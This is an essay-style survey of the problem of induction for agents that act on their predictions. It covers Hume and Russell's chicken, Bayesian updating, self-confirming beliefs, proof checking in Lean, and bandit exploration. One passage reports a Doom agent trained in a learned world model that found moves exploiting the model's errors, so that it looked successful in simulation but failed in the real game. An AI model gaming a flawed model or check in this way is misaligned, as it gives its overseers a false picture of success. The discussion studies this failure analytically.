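# The problem of induction for systems that act on their own predictions

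## The problem of induction when the reasoner also acts

The problem of induction is the question of what justifies an inference from things people have observed to things they have not. For example, people infer that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and restated it more briefly in 1748. Philosophers still disagree about whether it has a solution.

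Hume's problem is usually described in terms of a reasoner who observes the world and forms expectations about it. Most reasoners also act on their expectations. A doctor treats a patient, an employer hires an applicant, and a robot reaches for a cup. Here, "system" means any reasoner that acts on its own predictions, whether it is a person, an animal or a machine. A system's predictions affect what it observes next. Acting on them can change the events it predicted, and can lead it into harm that no later observation repairs. This raises a practical question in addition to Hume's, which is how a system can find out that its predictions are wrong.

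### Hume's argument

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume notes that bread of a certain colour and consistency has nourished him before, and that he expects similar bread to nourish him again. He grants that everyone draws this inference, but asks what reasoning leads from the past cases to the next one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument premise by premise. The inference about bread depends on the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which commentators call the Uniformity Principle. Anyone who wants to justify the inference must therefore justify the principle. Hume allows only two kinds of argument for the principle: demonstration, which works from the relations between ideas as geometry does, and reasoning about matters of fact, which draws on experience.

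Demonstration establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Hume imagines a substance that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Nobody expects these things, but anyone can conceive them clearly, so demonstration cannot prove that nature is uniform.

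Any argument from experience that nature will stay uniform is circular. It infers future uniformity from past uniformity, and this step from observed cases to unobserved ones is the step in dispute. Russell (1912) restates the circle in the chapter "On Induction" of *The Problems of Philosophy*. People have experience of "past futures", days that once lay ahead and turned out to resemble the days before them, but not of future futures. Appealing to the laws of motion to support tomorrow's sunrise does not help, since the only ground for expecting those laws to hold tomorrow is that they have held until now. Russell gives up certainty and asks only whether repetition makes another instance more probable. He concludes that even this requires a principle that experience can neither prove nor disprove.

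Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant that induction is unjustified. The dominant, sceptical reading is that he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Garrett and David Owen read him as describing how minds work, without judging what they are entitled to believe. For a system that has to act, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because on either reading its predictions rest on an assumption it cannot check in advance.

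Hume's answer is custom, or habit. After seeing flame and heat together often enough, a mind expects heat at the sight of flame, as unavoidably as it feels love for a benefactor. A child who has touched a candle flame keeps away from candles without constructing any argument. Custom governs conduct as well as belief. Without it, nobody could fit means to ends, and there would be "an end at once of all action". Hume also anticipates the objection that his own behaviour refutes his doubts. He replies that he is "quite satisfied in the point" as an agent, but as a philosopher he wants to know the foundation of the inference.

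An agent can be quite satisfied and also mistaken.

### Russell's chicken and Goodman's riddle

Russell gives the example of a chicken that a man feeds every day of its life until he wrings its neck. Russell remarks that more refined views about the uniformity of nature would have been useful to the chicken. His chicken only expects food. Suppose that it also acts on this expectation, walking up to the man each morning because doing so has always brought a meal. On the last morning, this puts it within his reach. Every earlier day had confirmed the chicken's rule, so it had the most evidence for the rule on the morning when following it was fatal.

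The chicken's experience fits the rule "the man brings food every morning" and the rule "the man brings food every morning until the chicken is fat enough to eat" equally well. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman generalized this point by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if people first observe it before some future date and it is green, or if they first observe it later and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, yet the two descriptions lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. A reasoner therefore can't apply the rule "expect the future to resemble the past" until someone specifies in which respects.

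Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the riddle by counting the rules that fit a learner's data. In their example, a rule assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 another number in the same range, and the learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these cases, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values for 0. The value 0 may seem the natural choice, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (in arithmetic that wraps round at 19) also fits all three cases and gives 9. A learner who begins by treating every rule as equally likely will therefore still treat every answer about an unseen number as equally likely, however much data the learner has seen.

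Ebtekar and colleagues argue that success on earlier problems cannot be the root justification for preferring some rules to others, because the same count applies to the sequence of problems. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution in which creatures are born wired to compute some rule, and each day those that answer wrongly die. After three days every survivor gets 4, 8 and 11 right. If the original population contained all rules in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. The learner therefore needs some preference from the start, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring rules that a short computer program can express, given the information the learner already has.

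Learning theory, the mathematical study of when a learner can generalise from examples, also needs an assumption. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recommends Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework to philosophers. In this framework, a learner who finds a hypothesis that fits enough past examples can be confident that it will also fit most future ones. The guarantee requires that the set of hypotheses be suitably limited and that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones. The second condition is Hume's uniformity, stated as a premise. This premise is reasonable for an observer in a stable world, but less secure for a system whose actions help determine which examples come next.

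### The loop of prediction and action

A system that acts on its own predictions runs in a loop. It observes something and updates its model, which is its representation of how the world works. It uses the model to predict what will follow each action, then chooses an action using its policy, the rule for picking an action given what it has observed. It observes the result, and the loop starts again. The residual is the difference between the result it predicted and the result it observed.

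*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes every stage of the loop explicit in a software framework for AI agents that must play games without knowing the rules. The agent writes its current understanding of the game as a computer program, and the framework checks whether the program reproduces the whole record of past moves. The agent then uses the program to search for a plan without making real moves. Once the agent commits to a plan, the framework carries it out one move at a time and compares each result with the program's prediction. At the first mismatch, the framework discards the remaining moves and reports the unexpected result to the agent.

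For the step of adjusting the model there is a standard piece of mathematics, Bayes' rule. It relates the probability of a hypothesis *h* before some evidence *x* arrives (the prior) to its probability afterwards (the posterior):

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x)

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the chicken considers three hypotheses. Under "Steady", the man brings food every morning. Under "Erratic", he brings food on a random half of mornings. Under "Fattening", he brings food every morning until day 100, when he kills whatever comes to him.

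| Hypothesis | Prior | After 1 meal | After 10 meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| Erratic | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Fattening | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

The chicken has learned from ten meals in a row that Erratic is very unlikely. But Steady and Fattening gave those meals the same probability, so the odds between them are still the prior five to one and will stay there through day 99. Fattening is now more probable than it was at the outset. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) presents Bayes' rule as a reply to Hume, on the grounds that evidence entailed by a hypothesis makes that hypothesis more probable. This is true unless the hypothesis or the evidence was already certain, but the same evidence also raises the probability of every other hypothesis that entails it, including Fattening, under which the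 chicken dies.

The example also shows the difference between predicting well and acting well. On the morning of day 100, the chicken thinks the probability of food is five in six, and a spectator with the same beliefs would be right to bet on food. But the chicken risks its life by walking up to the man. If staying away means missing one meal but staying alive, approaching him makes sense only if the chicken's life is worth less to it than five meals.

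### What action changes

Marcus Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* defines prediction as "guessing the future, but not influencing it". In Hutter's setting, the system may take actions and suffer losses, but its actions do not change the probabilities of future events, and it does as well as it can by minimising only its next expected loss. Without that restriction, the problem of induction changes in three respects.

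A system that acts on its predictions selects its own evidence. An employer who hires on the strength of a test finds out how the successful candidates perform, but Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, ask how anyone could assess the performance of the rejected applicants. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, treat this as a mismatch between the setting in which people learn and the setting in which they apply what they learned. They call an environment kind when the two settings match closely and feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked when feedback is missing or misleading. More data of the same sort may not help in a wicked environment, because a thousand further hires would still include nobody who failed the test. Passive observers also get skewed samples, but a system that acts skews its own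 sample in line with its existing predictions.

A reasoner's actions can also change the outcome it is predicting. Hogarth and colleagues retell a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues with his fingers. His predictions of typhoid always came true. By Thomas's account, he was spreading the disease with his hands. The anecdote is secondhand, and his examinations, rather than his forecasts, infected the patients. But he examined them that way because he trusted his theory, and each new case gave him another reason to trust it.

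*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) connects this kind of loop with Goodman's riddle. Learning theory deals with the riddle by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. When an algorithm's outputs feed back into its data, the simplest hypothesis is often the one the loop has amplified. The hypothesis that there is a loop is more complicated, and the loop goes undetected until a human intervenes. "Tongues reveal typhoid" is simpler than "tongues reveal nothing, and the man inspecting them carries the disease", so a preference for simplicity can favour the wrong hypothesis when the reasoner's actions affect the data.

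An error can also end the system's chance to learn. A spectator who wrongly predicts breakfast on day 100 can revise that belief afterward, but the chicken is dead and cannot. Hume insists that people discover causes only through experience. One of his examples is Adam, who, even with perfect reason, could not have told by looking at clear, running water that he would drown in it. If Adam had learned this by drowning, he could not have used the knowledge. Hume's child could use what a candle flame taught him because his burned finger healed.

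Much of the mathematics of learning by trial and error assumes that catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, is impossible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that such methods work only under this assumption. They may assume that actions have no lasting effect, that no effect is irreversible, or that the learner starts afresh after each episode. Without some such condition, a system that can learn about actions only by trying them cannot tell whether an untried action leads to great benefit or disaster. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same point about exploration, which means choosing an action in order to learn from the result. In an Atari game, the worst that can happen is a lost score or a damaged character. Outside such games, a bad choice may destroy the system or leave it in a trap, a state from which no later action can recover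 the loss.

### Feedback and verification

It is therefore necessary to distinguish feedback from verification, which everyday talk about "learning from experience" conflates. Feedback is whatever a system observes after it acts, so every action that leaves the system able to observe brings some. Verification is a comparison of prediction with observation that would probably have come out differently if the model were false, and it is less common than feedback.

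Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously, so he gives them better service than the others. Those customers then tip well, but their tips don't test his judgement. They would tip well if he can spot generous people, and also if customers are all alike and tip according to the service they get. His observations are equally probable under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many evenings he works.

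The waiter could test his judgement by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of those he expects to tip badly, then comparing the tips. If his judgement is sound, the experiment will lose him money. Einhorn and Hogarth think this dilemma is common, and they doubt that people who noticed it would choose to learn whether their judgement is sound.

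How well observations verify a hypothesis also depends on which rival it is compared with. The chicken's ten meals were a good test of Steady against Erratic, which would very probably have produced a missed breakfast by then, but they did not test Steady against Fattening, because the chicken would have received the same ten meals under either.

A system can also receive an observation that contradicts its model and still not change its plan. Zeng and colleagues removed from their framework the step that halts a plan at the first wrong prediction. In one game, the agent without this step assumed that refuelling stations were reusable, when each worked only once. It continued for 42 actions after the first mismatch, went back to a spent station and ran out of energy. On the ten hardest games, removing the step lowered an efficiency score that compares agents with first-time human players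 from 72.9% to 52.4%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused.

### Three views of how such a system finds its errors

One view is that acting corrects false models, because a system that relies on one will sooner or later do something that turns out differently from what it predicted. A precursor of this view is Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction as a method that will succeed if any method can. The chicken is a difficult case for this view, because acting did expose the chicken's error, but too late for the correction to help.

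The waiter's case poses another problem, because he may never be surprised. His belief may be self-confirming, meaning that even though it is false, it leads him to act in ways whose results never contradict it. Such cases motivate the view that a system must deliberately test actions its model predicts will turn out badly, and accept lost tips or worse as a result.

Deliberate testing still works only if the system has thought of the right alternative. A chicken that considered only Steady and Erratic could experiment every morning without arriving at Fattening, because its model would be misspecified, meaning that the truth would not be among its hypotheses. One view is therefore that the system must stay open to doubt about its model as a whole, and keep some caution for possibilities it has never formulated.

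People who hold these views can agree about Hume and still disagree about what a correct prediction shows when the system's own action helped make it correct. They also disagree about whether a system can detect from its own data that its model has failed, whether it can risk testing its model when some tests might kill it, and when it needs help from someone who can observe what it cannot.

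## The view that acting on predictions exposes their errors

On this view, a system can act on predictions without knowing that they are true, as long as it can correct them afterwards, and acting gives it a way to do so. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) argued this way about science, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has done so about machines since 2001.

### Induction as a self-correcting method

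Peirce called induction "the experimental testing of a theory". He accepted that its conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but justified the method by arguing that further use of it "must correct the error". In his manuscript *A Neglected Argument* (1908), he compared this to the certainty that a perfect coin, tossed often enough, will eventually come up heads. He thought that anyone who persists with induction will in the end reduce the error below any size chosen in advance.

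Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, notes that both critics and followers of Peirce have mostly denied that he could sustain his claim that induction corrects its own errors. Mayo defends the claim by separating the kinds of induction Peirce recognised. The weakest, crude induction, accepts a hypothesis because nothing has contradicted it so far, as Russell's chicken did. Scientific induction accepts a hypothesis only after a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed an error if there were one. Verification requires the same kind of test. A false belief based on crude induction will also be contradicted eventually, but the correction may come, in Mayo's words, "with a bang".

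Peirce also assumed that nobody was working against him. In a passage that Mayo reproduces in *(Part 3) Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2013), he grants that induction is valid only if "the supernal powers withhold their hands and let me alone". This condition fails for Russell's chicken, which got all its evidence from a man who was planning to eat it.

Hans Reichenbach, writing in 1938, conceded Hume's argument and defended induction on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his analogy of a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else will. Under Reichenbach's version of induction, the "straight rule", a reasoner who has seen an outcome in *m* of *n* events bets that its frequency will stay close to *m/n* as the series continues. If the frequency approaches a limit, then by definition it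 eventually stays within any chosen margin of that limit, and so do the reasoner's bets. If there is no limit, Reichenbach thought, no other method would succeed either.

Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, raises two objections to this argument. The first is that it supports countless other rules equally well, because they reach the same limit. For example, a rule that predicts poisoning from the first million loaves of bread, and follows the observed frequencies after that, has the same long-run guarantee. The second is that the argument doesn't cover series that have no limit, even though people can predict some of them. In a series of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the proportion of heads keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every toss.

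Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, restates the argument for methods of prediction. If a reliable method exists for some kind of prediction, it must have worked so far, so if only one method has worked, it is the only known candidate. If no reliable method exists, using this one does not reduce the chance of finding one. Huegerich concludes that there is "nothing to lose". Marc Lange had already objected to Reichenbach that such reasoning assumes that trying a method risks nothing. That assumption was false for the chicken. Huegerich also excludes grue-like rules by discounting any step in a method that has not yet affected its predictions. For 99 days, the "until day 100" in the Fattening hypothesis affected none of the chicken's predictions, so a chicken that followed this advice would have discarded the one hypothesis that could have warned it.

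### Knowledge that a machine can check for itself

In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposes a "verification principle" that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only where it can check that knowledge without human help. If the system can't check whether it is working, people have to find and correct its errors, and it can't grow beyond what they can monitor. Sutton's example of partial success is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It verified its choice of move by searching through the positions that could follow, but it scored those positions with a human-tuned formula that it never assessed. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, improved its own scoring formula as it played.

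In a note from the previous day, Sutton (2001) asks what a chair is. A robot might have a visual detector that responds to chairs, but it would rely on people to say when the detector was wrong. If the robot also has a routine for sitting down, and can measure whether it has succeeded, it can check and improve the detector itself. Acting without that measurement is not enough. Sutton describes robots that classify something as a doorway, fail to get through it, and go on classifying doorways as before, because their programming does not register the failure. He also concedes that verification takes a lot of work. "There is a book on the table" is a short sentence, but checking it involves everything the robot would see and feel while picking up the book.

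Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), apply this thinking to systems trained on human writing and human ratings. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it relies on existing beliefs about cakes, whereas a report from someone who has eaten the cake measures a consequence of the recipe. Silver and Sutton call measures of consequences grounded rewards, and also give exam results, resting heart rate and carbon dioxide levels as examples. They argue that a system without such grounding will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They suggest that an agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected those beliefs. Their proposed agent would model the effects of its actions and continually correct the model as its predictions fail. They think people could often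 correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error too, but they offer no guarantee.

In 2026 Sutton made the point about discovery, which he argued requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that a model which only generates text or images lacks evaluation, so it can produce a good new idea and fail to keep it. Sutton exempts systems that test what they generate, including the coding tool Claude Code, which can run the programs it writes, and AlphaProof, whose proofs a computer checks.

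### Proof checking as complete feedback

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel is the program that accepts or rejects them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trial and error, with Lean checking its proofs. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model first translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of it. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad,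 according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's AI, Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports finding no errors after running all 175,187 of the proof's files through Lean's kernel and then using a second, independently written checker on the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind the main theorems.

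The conditions for learning here are much better than they were for the chicken and the waiter. Feedback is about as complete as it can be, because a system can submit any proof and get a verdict. A failed attempt uses some computing time, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and the system can try again.

The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement attached to it, so someone has to make sure that this is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 papers does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched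 the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted.

Kernels can also have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding these bugs, and describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. Under heavy human supervision, Claude wrote one of the checkers and a proof that it is consistent. Verification in mathematics is therefore largely automatic, but people still decide what the theorem should say and which checkers to trust.

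### What theorems guarantee about prediction

Outside mathematics, a system can't have all its beliefs checked, but it does observe what follows its actions. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if a Bayesian reasoner's prior gives some weight to the truth, then with probability one, the probabilities it assigns to its future observations converge on the true ones. If the reasoner acts, those observations include the results of the actions it takes. The theorem doesn't cover what would have happened if it had acted differently.

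A simple argument also limits how many mistakes such a reasoner can make. Suppose that each observation has two possible values, that the true hypothesis always predicts the right one with certainty, and that its prior is *w*. The system always guesses the value it considers more probable. When it guesses wrong, it gave a probability of at most one half to what happened. So after *M* wrong guesses, the probability it gave in advance to the whole sequence is at most (1/2)^M. But that probability can't be less than *w*, because the true hypothesis contributes this much by itself. Therefore:

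M ≤ log₂(1/w)

The chicken gave the Fattening hypothesis a prior of 0.10. Because log₂(10) is about 3.3, it could make at most three wrong predictions about breakfast in its life, and it made one.

Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, developed in the 1960s, extends this guarantee to every pattern that a computer program can generate. It gives each program a prior that halves with every extra bit of length, much as Ebtekar and colleagues recommend. If the shortest program that generates the observations is *K* bits long, the predictor makes at most *K* wrong guesses. When the true process is random, the expected total of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most ½ ln(1/w), however long the sequence. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, but it shows that a good enough learner need not be wrong very often. These bounds don't account for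 how much harm each error does.

They also require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction avoids this requirement by applying induction to methods of prediction. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the predictions of all the methods it has access to. A method gets more weight the further its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own. In the long run, this strategy does as well as the best available method, whatever the world is like. For *m* methods and *n* rounds, with scores between 0 and 1 and a suitable scoring rule, its average shortfall is at most √(m/n), or 0.1 for ten methods after a thousand rounds.

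Schurz argues that this justifies ordinary induction too, since induction has so far been the most successful method. Tom Sterkenburg replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the theorem supports following the weighted average, which matches ordinary induction only while induction remains far more successful than its rivals.

Meta-induction requires observing how every method would have done, including those with little weight. This is easy in weather forecasting, because every forecast can be checked against the day's weather, no matter which forecaster people believed. But if two doctors recommend different treatments for the same patient, we can observe the result of only the treatment the patient receives. A system that acts can usually observe only the results of the actions it takes, so it can't apply Schurz's guarantee as it stands.

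### What success implies about a model

If acting corrects a system's model, then a system that succeeds at many different tasks should have an accurate one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem to this effect. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each consisting of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. From its choices alone, it is then possible to estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

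√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. The first requires an action to produce a particular result at most *k* times in a long run of tries, and the second requires it to do so more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the easier goal. As *k* rises, the agent switches from the second goal to the first, and the value of *k* at which it switches shows roughly how often the action produces the result.

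For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when the true probability is 0.5, and at most about 0.015 when it is 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem allows a highly competent agent to be unaware that a one-in-a-hundred disaster is possible.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that the environment's probabilities do not change over time. This last assumption is Hume's uniformity again. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other, which rules out traps such as the chicken's death.

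Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. The experiment shows that competence and an accurate model go together, but the agents learned from records of random actions, so it doesn't show that an agent would acquire either by acting on its own predictions.

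Later work extends the theorem and shows its limits. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves versions for agents that choose partly at random and for agents that can't observe everything. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts models from simulated robot arms trained to reach only four target positions. Arms that performed better tended to contain more accurate models. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals, a different model can account for the same behaviour. Success at a narrow job, such as the waiter's, is therefore weak evidence that a model is right.

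### The errors that acting finds

Acting is particularly good at exposing overestimates. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler point out that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by an independent random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options the average disappointment is about 1.54, because there are more chances for a large overestimate. Smith and Winkler propose using a prior to pull the estimates towards more typical values before comparing them.

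An agent that plans with a learned model has the same problem on a larger scale, because it searches through a huge number of possible plans and may pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom by having it practise only inside a learned model of the game. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. At one setting, it survived for an average of about 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. Making the model's predictions more random made these errors harder to exploit, and the best agent trained this way survived for about 1,092 steps in the real game.

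A plan that exploits an error in the model fails when the agent carries it out, and the agent can use the failure to correct the model, as defenders of this view claim. The more recent framework of Zeng and colleagues stops a plan at its first wrong prediction, so the agent detects such failures early.

Acting does much less to expose underestimates. Suppose the three estimates are 1.1, 0.3 and −0.7, each option's true value is 0, and trying an option reveals its value. The agent tries the first option, then the second, which now looks best, and lowers both estimates to 0. It never tries the third, because −0.7 looks worse than 0, and it would behave the same way if the third option were worth 5. Likewise, if Sutton's robot sits only on what its detector accepts, it will find out which things it mistook for chairs but not which chairs it missed.

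### One series for each action

Reichenbach's argument is about a single series of observations, which continues regardless of what the reasoner predicts. An agent has a separate series for each action it can take, and each series grows only when the agent takes that action.

Suppose that action A succeeds half the time and action B succeeds four times in five. An agent that doesn't know this tries each action once, and from then on takes whichever has the higher observed success rate. There is a one in ten chance that A succeeds on its first try and B fails, which gives observed rates of 100% for A and 0% for B. A's observed rate will then stay above zero however often A fails later, so the agent will never try B again. The straight rule will bring the agent's estimate for A arbitrarily close to the true rate of one half, as Reichenbach argued, but the estimate for B will stay at zero because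 the agent tried B only once.

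## The view that a system must test what its model tells it to avoid

On this view, a system that only takes the actions its model rates best will often leave the model's underestimates of other actions uncorrected. It must therefore sometimes take actions that the model rates as worse, and accept the expected loss, to check the model.

In the lecture *Science* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper asked when a theory counts as scientific. Conversational Leadership's *science as falsification* reproduces his conclusions, the first of which is that anyone who looks for confirmations can find them for nearly every theory. Popper held that a confirmation should count only if it results from a risky prediction, one that people would have expected to fail if they had not known the theory. For a scientist, a risky test mainly endangers the theory. But when an acting system's model predicts that an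 action will turn out badly, the direct way to test the prediction is to take the action, which will turn out badly if the model is right.

Engineers face the same problem when they design controllers for machines whose behaviour they don't fully know. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the idea of dual control, in which every signal both steers the machine and reveals how it responds. These functions can conflict. A pilot who holds the controls of an unfamiliar aircraft steady may fly level, but learns little about how it turns.

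### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. It knows from long experience that route A succeeds 45% of the time. Route B succeeds 70% of the time, but the robot has never tried it and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, Bayes' rule gives B an expected success rate of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after *s* successes in *n* tries. The robot always takes the route with the higher expected rate.

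At the start, B's expected rate is 1/2, so the robot tries B. If the first trip fails, the expected rate falls to 1/3, which is below 45%, and the robot switches to A. Its trips on A give it no information about B, so its estimate for B stays at 1/3 and it never tries B again. This happens with probability 30%.

The robot can also abandon B after a better start. It stays with B while successes and failures are equal in number, because B's expected success rate is then 1/2. During the first seven tries, it abandons B as soon as failures outnumber successes by one.

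| Tries of B | Successes and failures | Expected rate of B | Possible orders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.3 = 0.3000 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.0630 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 0.429 | 2 | 2 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.0265 |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | 0.444 | 5 | 5 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁴ = 0.0139 |

The probabilities add up to 40.3%. The fourth column counts only the orders in which failures were never ahead before the last try, since otherwise the robot would have left earlier.

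More tries can't raise this figure much. The robot never abandons B unless failures outnumber successes, because otherwise B's expected rate is at least 1/2. Let *r* be the probability that failures are ever ahead. They are ahead immediately with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7 the first try succeeds, and failures must then draw level and afterwards go one ahead, each of which has probability *r*. So

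r = 0.3 + 0.7r²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. Because B succeeds more often than it fails, successes may stay ahead forever, so *r* cannot be 1 and must be 3/7, or about 42.9%. The probability that the robot ever abandons B is therefore between 40.3% and 42.9%.

A robot that has abandoned route B loses 25 successes in every hundred trips, but nothing it observes indicates this, because route A continues to succeed 45% of the time, as the robot predicts.

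### Why planning ahead does not remove the problem

This robot considers only its next trip. A far-sighted robot would also consider what it might learn from trying B, since discovering that B is good would benefit every later trip. It would therefore try B again after a single failure, but it can still stop trying it too early.

Suppose the robot values each trip at 99% of the one before. After *k* failures in a row and no successes, B's expected rate is 1/(k + 2), so another try costs it 0.45 − 1/(k + 2) expected successes. The most the try could be worth is the benefit of learning B's exact rate at once, and then using B on all later trips if that rate is above 45%. This benefit comes to

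99 × 0.55^(k+2) / (k + 2)

where 99 is the combined value of all later trips relative to the present one. After five failures, another try costs about 0.31 successes and can bring at most 0.22, so the robot gives up on B. It then learns nothing new about B, which means that the same calculation gives the same answer on every later trip. Route B starts with five failures in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so the robot makes this mistake at least that often. If it values each trip at only 90% of the one before, three failures are enough, and the probability is at least 2.7%.

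Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied this problem for a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. Here the levers stand for the prices the seller could charge. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the best long-run policy may still never learn the demand at the price it stopped charging.

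The result depends on discounting. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding optimal rule leads to complete learning when there is no discounting. A robot that gave as much weight to its millionth trip as to its next one would keep testing B until it knew whether B was the better choice.

### When a greedy learner succeeds

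Some learners that never explore still find the best option. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when this happens in problems with finitely many options and hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives an average payoff for every option, and one hypothesis is true. The greedy learner starts with some data, then repeatedly finds the hypothesis that best fits its data, takes the best option under that hypothesis, and adds the result to its data.

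Their condition is self-identifiability. An inferior option is self-identifiable if knowing its exact average payoff is enough for the learner to show that it isn't the best. In symbols, if *f\** is the true hypothesis, the option *a* must be inferior under every hypothesis *f* for which f(a) = f\*(a). The problem is self-identifiable if every inferior option is.

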